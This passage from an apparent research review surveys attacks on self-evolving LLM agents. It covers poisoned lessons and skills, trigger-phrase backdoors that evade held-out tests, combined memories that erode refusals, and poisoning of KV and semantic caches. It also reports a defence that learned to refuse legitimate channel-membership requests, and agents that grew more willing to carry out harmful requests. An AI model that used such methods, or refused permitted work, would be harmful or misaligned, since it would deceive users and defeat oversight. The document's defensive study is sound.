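*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, argues that this kind of change can make a legitimate entry unsafe, because its scope or authority may grow beyond the conditions under which it was valid. The survey adds that success on one task is evidence that a lesson was useful, but doesn't justify using it more widely.

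Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, showed how an ordinary user can cause this deliberately. The user gives the agent unusual problems with correct solutions, all based on a method that rarely works for normal problems. Each problem comes with a warning that not using the method would lead to disaster. When the agent reviews its history, it turns the method into a high-priority general rule. Wang, Lou and colleagues think agents tend to examine outside text more critically than rules they wrote themselves, which would make such a rule harder to remove.

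The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agents got right. The first figure in each pair is for an agent that had learned from normal experience, and the second is for one that had learned from the attacker's cases.

| Agent | Maths | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 91.4 / 40.3 | 87.1 / 42.9 | 98.3 / 86.8 |
| GPT-4o, LangChain | 92.9 / 38.6 | 85.7 / 44.9 | 99.1 / 87.7 |
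| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 98.9 / 28.6 | 93.1 / 69.4 | 100 / 96.5 |

The attacked agent got fewer maths problems right than the basic GPT-4o agent with no memory, which got 82.6% right. In the tool tests, accuracy fell much less, but the number of steps more than doubled. The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate above 50% in all three areas with GPT-4o. For tool use, that figure must include something besides wrong answers, probably unnecessary tool calls.

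Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may be more vulnerable. The maths results fit this, but the medical results point the other way, and the GPT-5.4 agent also ran on different software. The solutions used in the attack are correct, but the disasters are hypothetical, so a checker that questioned the disasters might catch some cases.

In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) went further and used only real, verified successes. They first tried two existing attacks, which put the unwanted behaviour directly into the material an agent learns from. In 36 attempts, the skill-writing systems rejected the material 24 times, kept part of the behaviour nine times, and produced a skill with the complete behaviour only three times.

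In the paper's own attack, the attacker chooses which successful runs the agent learns from. These runs come from several kinds of task in which a particular behaviour was appropriate, and the attacker attaches notes that credit the behaviour for the success. Because the behaviour worked across these tasks, the skill-writing system keeps it but drops the conditions under which it is appropriate. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 95.71% over three benchmarks.

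This attacker can't change the runs or edit the skill, but choosing what an agent learns from still gives them a lot of power. Someone who contributes to a shared collection of past tasks might have that control, but a stranger who can only post a web page doesn't.

### Harmless lessons that do harm together

Two lessons can each be sensible but cause harm together. For example, an agent might learn to send finished reports to the contact named in the file, and to fill in a missing contact from the most recent email. If a file names no contact, the agent could then send a confidential report to whoever emailed last.

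Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, studied combinations of saved lessons that weaken an agent's refusals. Their attacker is a user who wants help with a harmful request. An attacking model gives the agent a series of harmless tasks, reads the lesson the agent saves from each, and uses it to choose the next task. In a new session, the model makes the harmful request in different words, and the agent draws on the saved lessons together. Each task and lesson must pass a check for harmful content on its own.

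Let *J*(*q*, *M*) be how far the agent complies with a harmful request *q* when its memory contains *M*. The damage done by *n* harmless tasks is

*J*(*q*, *Mₙ*) − *J*(*q*, *M*₀),

where *M*₀ is the memory before the attack and *Mₙ* the memory after it. Nothing in this definition requires any single entry to be harmful.

Yan and colleagues tested two self-improving agents, ReasoningBank and SE-Agent, on two standard sets of harmful requests. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 78% to 86% of requests, compared with 50% to 61% for the best competing attack in each test. With Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 87% to 94%, compared with 67% to 74%. The attack also reworded the final request, so these rates overstate the effect of the stored lessons alone.

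The attacker also has to be able to read the saved lessons, which only some products allow. Checking facts wouldn't expose these lessons, because they can all be true, whereas Gao and colleagues' divided entries, described earlier, add up to a false claim.

### Harm without an attacker

Stored lessons can make an agent less safe even if nobody has tampered with them. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (April 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested seven models with AWM and ReasoningBank. The agents learned only from harmless tasks, and the researchers then gave them harmful requests. With lessons from AWM, every model carried out more of these requests on all three benchmarks.

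The researchers also checked whether longer prompts might be the cause by replacing the lessons with extra detail in the system instructions, keeping the total length the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks that agents with ReasoningBank carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With lessons | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
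| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the increase. Lessons from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. In tests with GPT-4o, retrieving more of these lessons at once made the agent less safe, even though each one was harmless.

Lessons can make agents less safe partly by making them more competent. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some of these, the agent had been safe only because a formatting problem stopped it from finishing the task, and the lesson fixed that problem. Depending on the model, these made up 18% to 39% of the cases in household tasks and 0% to 17% in browser tasks.

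When agents also learned from harmful tasks that they had refused, they became safer but began to refuse harmless requests as well.

This kind of harm needs different remedies from a deliberate attack. Signatures and restrictions on who can contribute hinder an attacker, but they do nothing about lessons that an honest agent learned from honest work. These lessons cause damage only when a user makes a harmful request, so tests should check how the agent responds to such requests.

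### A defence that learned to refuse its users

Some security systems also learn from experience, such as Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which reviews an agent's actions after each task. If its judge model finds an attack, another model writes a security rule, which SED stores and applies in later tasks. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, a preprint by Noor and Jiang dated November 2026, showed that SED can correctly recognise an attack and still draw the wrong lesson from it.

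In a test of SED on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the agent, hidden text in material the agent read made it add an outsider to a private channel. SED recognised the attack, but it wrote a rule that treated membership changes in general as unsafe, when the rule should have been to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted text.

Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards, it completed 18 (36%) and refused at least one in each of the ten runs. In a second set of ten runs, it completed 52%. The agent still completed all its unrelated tasks, and SED still blocked the original injection in all 60 trials. The attacker had made the defence stricter, so a test that measured only whether it stopped attacks would not have detected the problem.

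One attack was enough to plant the rule, and more attacks didn't broaden it. The effect weakened as the agent did more ordinary work, but the rule stayed in memory. The attack requires an agent that follows the initial injection. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. Five more direct attempts to corrupt SED, including one to mislead its judge with forged evidence, also failed.

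Noor and Jiang found that the same thing can happen by accident. SED's judge sometimes mistakes a legitimate but sensitive action for an attack, and SED then learns to refuse similar requests.

To avoid overly broad rules, SED tests each new rule before saving it. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the kind the rule covers, and a second check looks for a missing condition about who made the request. If the rule is too broad, SED has up to two attempts to narrow it, and the new version must still catch the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, SED narrowed nine, and one remained too broad. This testing greatly reduced wrongful refusals but didn't eliminate them.

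### Reading lessons and testing them

A checker that only reads a lesson often can't tell whether it is too general. For example, the advice to delete repeated rows before totalling a table looks reasonable, but the lesson no longer includes the details that would show when it applies. Access rules are easier to check because a sensible rule should nearly always depend on who made the request. For most other kinds of lesson, the missing condition is harder to predict.

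A check that examines one lesson at a time can't detect harmful combinations, because the harm depends on the whole set. Checking every set in advance is impractical, since a store of 1,000 lessons contains about 166 million possible sets of three. The software could instead check the retrieved lessons together with the user's request, just before the agent uses them.

Another option is to test a new lesson on held-out tasks that differ from the one that produced it. This would probably catch the rules in OEP, because a fall in maths accuracy from 91% to 40% would show up on almost any set of ordinary problems. The tasks need known answers, since ReasoningBank's judge is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The agent should also run with the rest of its memory in place, or the test will miss lessons that do harm only in combination with other memories.

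The lessons that Zhao and colleagues studied would have passed tests of usefulness alone, because such lessons help agents finish more tasks. The test set therefore needs harmful requests that the agent should refuse, and also legitimate requests that look risky, to catch the kind of mistake SED made.

Rare failures are harder to find. If a lesson causes harm in a fraction *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* = 1% and 100 tests, that chance is about 37%. An attacker can make the failure even harder to find by making the bad behaviour depend on a phrase that no test contains.

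Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), in *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in an agent's skills using only ordinary queries. The queries made the agent follow a hidden rule and state it in its reasoning, and the skill-writing system then copied the rule into a skill. In their example, the skill edits invoices correctly but also replaces the payment account when a request contains a particular phrase.

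Luo and colleagues tested four models on two skill-writing systems, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill. SkillOpt already uses held-out tasks to choose between versions of a skill. Averaged over three benchmarks, the hidden action still occurred in 46% to 71% of the SkillOpt tasks that contained the phrase, depending on the model, and in 70% with GPT-5.5. The range for Trace2Skill was almost the same. On tasks without the phrase, Qwen3-VL-235B was right 43.9% of the time with the poisoned SkillOpt skill and 47.2% with a clean one, a difference that a small test set could easily miss.

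If a bad lesson gets through, an agent like AWM's may build other workflows on it, and these remain after someone deletes the original lesson. Chen and colleagues found little research on how to repair these workflows, or on whether the bad behaviour returns once the agent starts learning again.

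## Reused caches of model reasoning

Some systems save the vectors that a model computed while reasoning, rather than a written lesson, and feed them directly back into the model during a later task. An operator can't read these vectors as they could a stored lesson. The vectors can also carry the influence of text that the system has since deleted, so a check of the remaining text may find nothing wrong.

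### Reuse for speed

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can write the first word of its answer, so a long prompt makes the user wait. Reusing the KV cache across requests shortens the wait. If thousands of requests begin with the same system prompt, the model needs to process that prompt only once.

*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compares two ways of reusing a cache. Prefix reuse, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI use, requires the new prompt to match the stored one from the first token. Position-independent reuse, which the commercial platform LMCache offers, stores the vectors for a chunk of text and reuses them wherever that chunk appears, whatever comes before it. It produces more matches than prefix reuse and saves more time.

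Prefix reuse gives the model the same vectors it would have computed anyway, because everything before the reused text is the same. In position-independent reuse, the model computed the cached vectors after some other text, so they differ from the ones it would compute in the current context.

### Reuse of earlier reasoning

Reused vectors can also make a model more accurate. In *Log-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that works through a question in several steps, writing a response at each. When it finishes, the software runs the model over all the responses in order but saves only the vectors for the last one. Chen and colleagues treat the last response as a summary of the task, and its vectors also reflect the earlier responses. For a new question, the software finds the three most similar saved responses and puts their vectors at the start of the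 model's context.

They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions that require combining facts (Musique and 2WikiMultiHop) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and maths (GPQA and MMLU-Pro). The agent built its store from 70% of the questions in each set and then answered the rest.

| Question set | Correct, no store (%) | Correct, with store (%) | Average steps, no store | Average steps, with store |
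|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | 27.0 | 32.2 | 3.90 | 2.68 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 51.6 | 55.2 | 2.49 | 1.84 |
| GPQA | 18.5 | 30.4 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.3 | 42.3 | 1.58 | 1.36 |

The largest gain, on GPQA, was measured on about 135 test questions. The agent got 25 of them right without the store and 41 with it. Each question has four options, so guessing would have got about 34 right. The agent without the store probably fell below that because it had only three steps and sometimes used them up before answering.

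The store contained both correct and incorrect reasoning. Chen and colleagues didn't use the known answers to filter it, since a real system usually wouldn't have them. In a longer test that allowed 20 to 25 steps, the stored reasoning corrected the agent's answers to 309 questions across the four sets, but it also led the agent to wrong answers on 226 questions that it had answered correctly without it.

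In one example, the agent had to find which role the producer of the film *Mistress* played in *The Godfather Part II*. Without the store, it took nine steps and named the actor, Robert De Niro, instead of the role. With the store, it gave the right answer, Vito Corleone, in one step. But its reasoning named a different man, Barry Primus, as the producer, so the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning. The answer seems to have come from a saved response to another question about De Niro. A false saved response might have influenced the agent just as much.

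### Conditioned and plain caches

The vectors of a response reflect earlier text because of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. In each layer, the model has one vector per token. Let *H* be the matrix of these vectors. The model multiplies *H* by three learned matrices to get the queries *Q*, the keys *K* and the values *V*, and then computes

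Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d* + *M*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of each key vector. The product *QK*ᵀ contains a score for how relevant each token is to each other token. The mask *M* adds 0 to a token's scores for itself and for the tokens before it, and −∞ to its scores for later tokens. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1, with a weight of 0 for later tokens. The output for a token is therefore a weighted average of its own value and the values of earlier tokens.

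Suppose each vector is a single number. A token in the passage has the value 1 and a weight of 0.8, and a token before the passage has the value 5 and a weight of 0.2. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. If the passage stands alone, its token gets all the weight and the output is 1. The next layer computes its keys and values from these outputs, so the keys and values also differ, even though the token is the same.

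Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, name the two results. Let *R*₁ be some earlier text and *R*₂ the passage that follows it. To build the conditioned cache of *R*₂, the software runs the model over *R*₁ and *R*₂ together, then keeps only the keys and values for *R*₂. To build the plain cache, it runs the model over *R*₂ alone. The difference between them is the residual:

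Δ = *C*(conditioned) − *C*(plain).

Both caches belong to exactly the same words. Deleting *R*₁ afterwards doesn't remove its influence, because the vectors for *R*₂ already include it.

These models encode a token's position by rotating its key vector, so a difference in position could confuse the comparison. Zhu and colleagues therefore rotate both caches to the same position, which leaves the effect of *R*₁ as the only difference. Chen and colleagues similarly rotate saved vectors when they move them into a new prompt, and this doesn't remove the influence of the earlier text either. They intend that influence, since log-augmented generation relies on saving caches conditioned on earlier text.

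### Poison in discarded reasoning

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this if many users share a store of reasoning caches. In their attack, R²ECAP, the attacker uses the chat like anyone else and can't read or edit the store. In the attacker's session, the model reasons from a false premise and then writes a final response that states the attacker's preferred conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A safety checker reads only the final response. The system then discards the reasoning and stores the response's conditioned cache, which a later user's question can retrieve.

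Zhu and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA and two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. On GPQA, the attack succeeded if the model chose a particular wrong option. On the programming tasks, the code had to run and do one specific wrong thing, such as sorting a list in the wrong direction. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for a later user who asks the question the attacker prepared for, and the second is for related questions.

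| Model | GPQA | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73 / 24 | 57 / 44 | 61 / 28 |
| GLM-4-9B | 79 / 22 | 71 / 46 | 77 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 / 20 | 40 / 37 | 67 / 22 |

The attack succeeded in 40% to 79% of cases when the same question was repeated, and in 16% to 46% when the question was only related. The GPQA results for related questions are weak evidence, because a model guessing at random would choose the attacker's option 25% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also note that the models sometimes chose it without a cache. The GPQA questions in a group often had little in common except a word such as "quantum". The programming results are stronger evidence, since a model is unlikely to make one specific programming error by chance. But the samples were small, and the 16% on BigCodeBench is eight tasks out of 50.

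The tests with related questions also favoured the attacker. Zhu and colleagues built the store from poisoned traces, and the system retrieved the three most similar entries for each question. They don't mention any unpoisoned entries that the system could have retrieved instead. Earlier tests with text memories showed that correct entries on the same subject can greatly weaken an attack, and the same may be true here.

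The researchers compared the two kinds of cache for the same retained response. The conditioned cache led to the attacker's answer more often than the plain cache with every model and dataset, and the gap was widest on the programming tasks. The retained text was identical in both cases, so the discarded reasoning must have caused the difference.

The hidden influence was rarely enough by itself, however. A simpler attack that supplied misleading reasoning but didn't control the final response succeeded in 0% to 12% of the programming cases, compared with 40% to 77% for the full attack. The attack seems to work best when the visible response states the false conclusion and the vectors also carry the reasoning that led to it.

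A second test removed the false conclusion from the visible text altogether. Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of earlier passages that were identical except that one named a target *t*₀ and the other a target *t*₁. The retained passage mentioned neither. They then measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred one target to the other:

*m* = log *P*(*t*₁) − log *P*(*t*₀).

If the cache carries the earlier passage's target, *m* should be higher after the passage that named *t*₁. It was higher in 83 of 96 pairs. The median increase was 0.34, which multiplies the odds of *t*₁ over *t*₀ by about 1.4. The average effect was largest for yes-or-no inferences (1.6) and smallest for arithmetic (0.1). This test measures only a preference between two words, and the researchers added the difference between the caches to the model's vectors artificially. The result supports the explanation but doesn't show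 how often such a passage would change a real answer.

A text detector for malicious text and prompt injections flagged about 1% of the retained responses. The misleading reasoning was no longer present for it to detect. Zhu and colleagues tested only this detector, and only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

### HijackKV and honest text with altered vectors

HijackKV exploits position-independent reuse, where the software matches a piece of text to a stored copy and ignores what came before it. Suppose a company's staff often ask an assistant about the same FAQ list. The attacker sends the assistant that list with other text in front of it, and the software stores the vectors it computed for the list in that context. When a colleague later asks about the list, the software loads those stored vectors. The colleague's prompt contains only the genuine list and none of the attacker's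 text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% in a single attempt. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, they produced their chosen answer every time when the software reused the vectors unchanged. The text in front has to be optimised. Random text of the same length never worked, and an ordinary passage of misinformation about three times as long worked 23.5% of the time.

The optimisation normally requires a copy of the target model. When the attackers prepared the text on Llama-3.1-8B and used it against the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, the larger model gave their chosen answer about 37% of the time. It gave some answer other than its usual one about 75% of the time, so an attack that didn't produce the chosen answer could still do damage.

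Engineers already knew that mismatched vectors make answers worse. On HotpotQA, position-independent reuse cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 73% to 58% with no attacker involved. Systems such as CacheBlend therefore recompute a small share of the vectors in the new context. Recomputing 10% of them raised accuracy to 68%, but the attack still succeeded 89% of the time.

The main experiments assume that the attacker's vectors get into the shared cache. In practice, a popular document may already be cached with honest vectors, and a rarely used one may never be used again. Zhang, Wang and colleagues think the attack suits moderately popular documents. How long an entry stays in the cache depends on the rules for removing old entries.

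R²ECAP did better than HijackKV in eight of the nine comparisons that Zhu and colleagues ran. But they ran HijackKV with a smaller search, and its success rates of 2% to 68% were far below those in the original HijackKV paper, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more dangerous. A clearer difference is that R²ECAP needs only ordinary chat access and took about 10 seconds to prepare per case, compared with about 800 seconds for HijackKV.

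### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores finished answers. When a question arrives, the software compares its vector with those of earlier questions, much as a retriever does with passages. If the similarity is above a threshold, the software returns the stored answer without running the model. For example, "How do I reset my password?" and "What's the way to change a forgotten password?" could share one answer. Amazon and Microsoft support such caches in their cloud services.

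The attacker asks a question that produces a harmful answer but whose vector is close to that of an ordinary question. The cache then gives the harmful answer to the next person who asks the ordinary question. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *LaCache*. They explain that the poisoned request contains the victim's question word for word, along with text that steers the model to a different answer. Their version made the model give the attacker's answer in about 73% of attempts. An undefended cache then matched 82% to 95% of those answers to the victim's question.

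Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that the weakness is inherent in the design. Security systems use hash functions, which turn data into short codes. A good hash function produces a completely different code when the input changes slightly, which makes it hard to find two inputs with the same code. A semantic cache needs the opposite, because it has to match similar questions.

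They also give a lower bound on the share of wrong matches. For one stored answer, let *h* be the share of all questions that match it and *g* the share for which it is correct. The correct matches can't exceed *g*, so the share of matches that are wrong is at least

1 − *g*/*h*.

If a cached answer is correct for 1% of questions (*g*) but matches 1.25% of them (*h*), at least a fifth of its matches are wrong. When a cache is strict enough that *h* is no larger than *g*, this bound doesn't guarantee any wrong matches, but an attacker can still search for a rare question that matches when it shouldn't.

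In experiments with 50 ordinary questions, Zhang, Liu and colleagues got about 81% of them to match a poisoned cache entry on Amazon's service and 88% on Microsoft's. In a test with a financial agent, a user asked about market news, and the cache returned a stored response that included an order to sell 5,000 shares, which the agent placed.

In all these attacks, the system saves the result of a computation and drops some of the text that produced it. The victim of a semantic cache attack at least sees the harmful answer, whereas in HijackKV and R²ECAP the influence is in vectors that nobody can usefully read.

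### Inspecting everything that shaped a cache

The most direct fix is to inspect the prompt, the intermediate reasoning and the final response before saving anything. Zhu and colleagues suggest this for reasoning caches but didn't test it. For each entry, the checker would have to read the prompts and several responses instead of a single response. Vectors saved directly from a live session also depend on any older caches the session loaded, so the checker has to inspect the text behind those caches too.

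Reasoning from a false premise need not contain a command, so the checker would have to compare the reasoning with the original question to notice that the premise had changed. The operator may no longer have the discarded text for caches already in a store. Without it, those entries can't be checked this way, and the only safe course is to delete or rebuild them.

### Recomputing a cache from inspected text

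A system could instead save only the text it has inspected and compute fresh vectors from it. For log-augmented generation, this means storing the last response either as a plain cache or as text that the model rereads in each new task. Chen and colleagues tested both as competitors to their own method rather than as defences, so their results show how much accuracy is lost with this repair. The figures are percentages of new questions that the agent answered correctly.

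| What the store provides | Musique | 2WikiMultiHop | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned cache | 32.2 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Plain cache | 28.7 | 48.3 | 19.3 | 40.7 |
| The response as text | 30.7 | 55.0 | 18.5 | 42.0 |

The plain cache is a poor substitute, since it left the agent less accurate on 2WikiMultiHop and MMLU-Pro than having no store at all. Text did nearly as well as the conditioned cache on every benchmark except GPQA, where the difference again comes from about 16 questions. Text also takes far less space than the cached vectors, which filled 38 gigabytes for roughly 1,700 Musique questions, or about 22 megabytes per question. However, text requires some extra computation because the model has to process it each time, and the agent needed slightly more steps. On this evidence, many systems could give up conditioned caches without losing much.

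Recomputing the cache from the retained text removes the influence of discarded text, but the retained text can still mislead. In R²ECAP, the retained response states the attacker's conclusion, and a model that reads it may treat it as true. The entry is then like any other false record in a text memory. An inspector can see everything the model will receive but may still miss a plausible falsehood.

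HijackKV is different because the visible text is harmless. Recomputing the whole cache in the new context eliminates the attack, but also the time saved by reusing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 73% of cases when the software recomputed 20% of the reused vectors. Recomputing 80% lowered this to 11.5%, with about 3.5 times the overhead. An attacker who prepares for partial recomputation can regain some of the lost success. Deleting half the cache with two existing defences still left a success rate of 79%, and compressing the cache was even less effective.

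Software can also process each chunk alone before caching it, so that no earlier text can influence the cached version. Zhang, Wang and colleagues say their attack is less applicable to systems that do this, but they didn't test one. Processing chunks separately loses the connections between them, which can make the model's answers worse.

Liang and colleagues found a form of recomputation for semantic caches that takes much less computing power. When a new question matches a stored one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The software returns the stored answer only if its first 20 tokens are similar to the fresh ones. The attacker controls the wording of the poisoned question but has much less control over how an honest answer to the victim's question begins.

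In the main tests, LaCache reduced the share of poisoned answers that reached the victim from 79–95% to at most 4%. The cache still matched 85–93% of harmless rephrased questions, and Liang and colleagues estimate that it kept 73–97% of the computing savings. In a comparison of defences against four attacks, LaCache let through at most 14% of poisoned answers. A consistency check from Wu and colleagues let through 41–72%, and an LLM judge let through 1–87%, depending on the attack.

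The check can miss an answer that begins correctly and turns harmful after the first 20 tokens. When Liang and colleagues tried this attack, 17% of attempts reached the victim. In 29 of the 34 successful cases, the genuine answer came first, often followed by text that contradicted it, so a careful reader might notice. The method's mathematical guarantee also doesn't cover misinformation that stays close in meaning to the true answer, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise correct medical answer.

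### Keeping caches private

If each user has a separate cache, one user's poisoned entry can't reach another user. Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend considering this for semantic caches and expect it to stop attacks between users entirely. They also expect fewer matches, more calls to the model and many near-identical copies of the same entry, but didn't measure these drawbacks. They did test a weaker defense that keeps the cache shared but adds a secret string to every question before the software computes its vector. This lowered the match rate of poisoned entries by at most 21 percentage points, so most still matched.

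Private caches of reasoning would need a lot of storage, at 22 megabytes per question, and a new user would start with nothing to reuse. They would also give little protection against an outsider whose text the user's agent reads. If a false claim in a web page changes the agent's reasoning, that reasoning can be saved in the user's private cache and reused in later tasks. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

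Operators can let users share a prefix cache without the risk of poisoning, provided that the software checks the match correctly, because prefix reuse can't bring in the influence of text outside the current prompt. Sharing still reduces privacy, since a faster reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

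## What sharing between users gains and exposes

Separate stores limit the spread of poison, but each user's agent must then learn everything for itself. How much risk to accept from a shared store depends on how much it helps. Tests of two systems from 2026, ShareMem and Federation over Text, measured what agents gain when they share general lessons instead of raw records.

### Shared experience, private preferences

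*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, which is designed for settings such as a company where every employee has a personal agent. If one employee's agent works out a good way to write a certain kind of program, colleagues could use the method but may not want that employee's rules for naming variables. ShareMem therefore stores methods and preferences separately. An experience describes how to do a task and which preferences to look up. The agent finds those preferences in its own user's store and can't read anyone else's.

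After a task, a language model compares what happened with similar experiences in the user's own store, and adds, replaces or removes entries. If anything changes, the model decides whether to edit the shared store as well. Its instructions are to replace specific details with general placeholders. For a new task, the software selects up to five experiences from the two stores together, prioritizing those from the same website or type of service.

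Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with a matching agent that used only its own user's memory. Mind2Web tests single steps on recorded web pages, VitaBench 2.0 covers services such as deliveries and travel, and MemoryCode checks whether code follows a user's rules. Each pair of scores (out of 100) lists the agent with only its own user's memory first and ShareMem second.

| Model | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
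|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 43.1 / 47.2 | 26.9 / 29.1 | 66.4 / 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2 / 48.0 | 22.6 / 25.0 | 78.4 / 78.5 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 40.7 / 43.1 | 18.3 / 19.7 | 56.2 / 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.3 / 47.6 | 21.9 / 23.1 | 68.1 / 69.0 |

Sharing experience between users raised every score, but by about four points at most. A user's own preferences mattered far more. On VitaBench, they raised Qwen's success rate from 7% to 27%, and shared experience added two more points.

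The web test also favoured sharing, because the researchers divided the training records so that no user had experience of the websites in their own test tasks. When users had such experience about half the time, Qwen's gain from sharing fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. When nearly all of them had it, sharing no longer helped.

One version also let agents retrieve colleagues' preferences, each labelled with its owner and marked as only a hint. This version scored lower on average than ShareMem with every model on both tests that involved preferences. In some failures, the agent applied a colleague's preference to its own user, despite the label and an instruction not to.

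The main experiments included no malicious contributors, but one of them shows how much sharing depends on good records. In the main web test, the agents learned from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with the agents' own, less reliable attempts, ShareMem lost 5.9 points, while the agent with only its own user's memory lost 1.5. This 4.4-point difference is about as large as the gain from sharing, so sharing those records probably didn't help.

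On VitaBench, agents learned from their own work and still gained from sharing. But only tasks that the benchmark's evaluator gave full marks could add to the store, and most companies have no evaluator like that.

### Insights pooled from many agents

Federated learning trains one model on many devices, which send changes to the model's weights but not their data. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to written lessons. Each agent works on its own task, reflects on how it solved the task, and sends a server a short description of the method without the task itself. The server groups related descriptions, merges them into general insights, and sends the whole library of insights to every agent for the next round. One description can contribute to several insights. The process uses no correct answers or ratings.

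In one experiment, OpenClaw agents running DeepSeek V4 Flash built a library from 23 everyday tasks in the PinchBench benchmark. Yao and colleagues then tested agents on those tasks, on other PinchBench tasks, and on a different benchmark, ClawEval.

| What the agents receive | Original 23 tasks (%) | New PinchBench tasks (%) | ClawEval (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.1 | 84.7 | 56.5 |
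| Raw records, retrieved by search | 87.0 | 62.4 | 45.8 |
| All the descriptions, unmerged | 87.0 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| Insights merged within each agent only | 89.9 | 77.4 | 73.7 |
| Insights merged across agents | 94.2 | 92.2 | 74.7 |

Raw records made agents much worse at new tasks. This is good for security, because these long stretches of unprocessed text were both the most dangerous thing to share and the least useful. Merging experience across agents added 15 points on the new PinchBench tasks but only one point on ClawEval, so most of the improvement on ClawEval must have come from something else.

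The researchers also built a library from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects, using 2,500 agents running on a weak model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The library raised that model's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 53.5% to 69.0%. The average gain across all seven sets of tasks in the two experiments was 11.9 points.

Most of the agents' descriptions from the exam came from wrong answers, but the library still helped. Merging therefore seems to tolerate ordinary mistakes, which tend to differ between agents. But an attacker could send many descriptions that all support the same false lesson, and the server has no correct answers to check them against. The main experiments don't include such an attacker.

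Both systems work best with a small shared store. Federation over Text produced about 25 insights on average. In a test of ShareMem on groups of 20 coding histories, merging left between 1 and 40 shared entries, compared with more than 460 when the system only added entries. The agents scored higher with the smaller store. A person could read 40 entries before anyone used them. But a bad entry in a store that small competes with few others, and in Federation over Text every agent receives it.

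### Honest users who mislead each other

A shared store can do harm even if everyone who uses it is honest. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang and colleagues found that one user's harmless conventions misled an agent working for another. Each of the 34 conventions they wrote specified what a term means, how to process data, or how to go about a task.

For example, a user asks a Slack assistant to post notes in the general channel. The assistant explains that this channel is only for announcements and suggests another one, and the user agrees. Later, a colleague asks the assistant to post a survey in the channel with the most members. The general channel is the largest, but the assistant posts in the other one, which halves the survey's audience. In another case, one user approves a count of messages that leaves out any with links, and a colleague who wants all messages counted gets the wrong ranking.

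Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy. Before the system saves an interaction, a model rewrites it to keep the reusable content and remove anything that applies only to that user. If the model can't separate the two, the system saves nothing. The table shows the percentage of later runs that changed, first without rewriting and then with it. MIMIC-III and eICU are hospital databases.

| Kind of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
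|---|---|---|---|
| What a term means | 59 / 28 | 89 / 63 | 83 / 0 |
| How to process data | 69 / 47 | 67 / 7 | 20 / 7 |
| How to go about a task | 44 / 41 | 64 / 50 | 67 / 7 |
| All | 60 / 41 | 71 / 33 | 57 / 6 |

Rewriting nearly solved the problem on Slack, where the store held only conversation. The hospital agent also stores the program code that answered each question. Rewriting removed a user's explanation that costs should be rounded, but the code still rounded them, and the agent copied that code for the next user. A convention about how to do a task is much harder to remove than a rounding rule, because it can shape the whole program instead of occupying one identifiable place.

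On eICU without rewriting, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so users had almost no warning. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents could write new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing stored code, much as a system can recompute a cache from inspected text.

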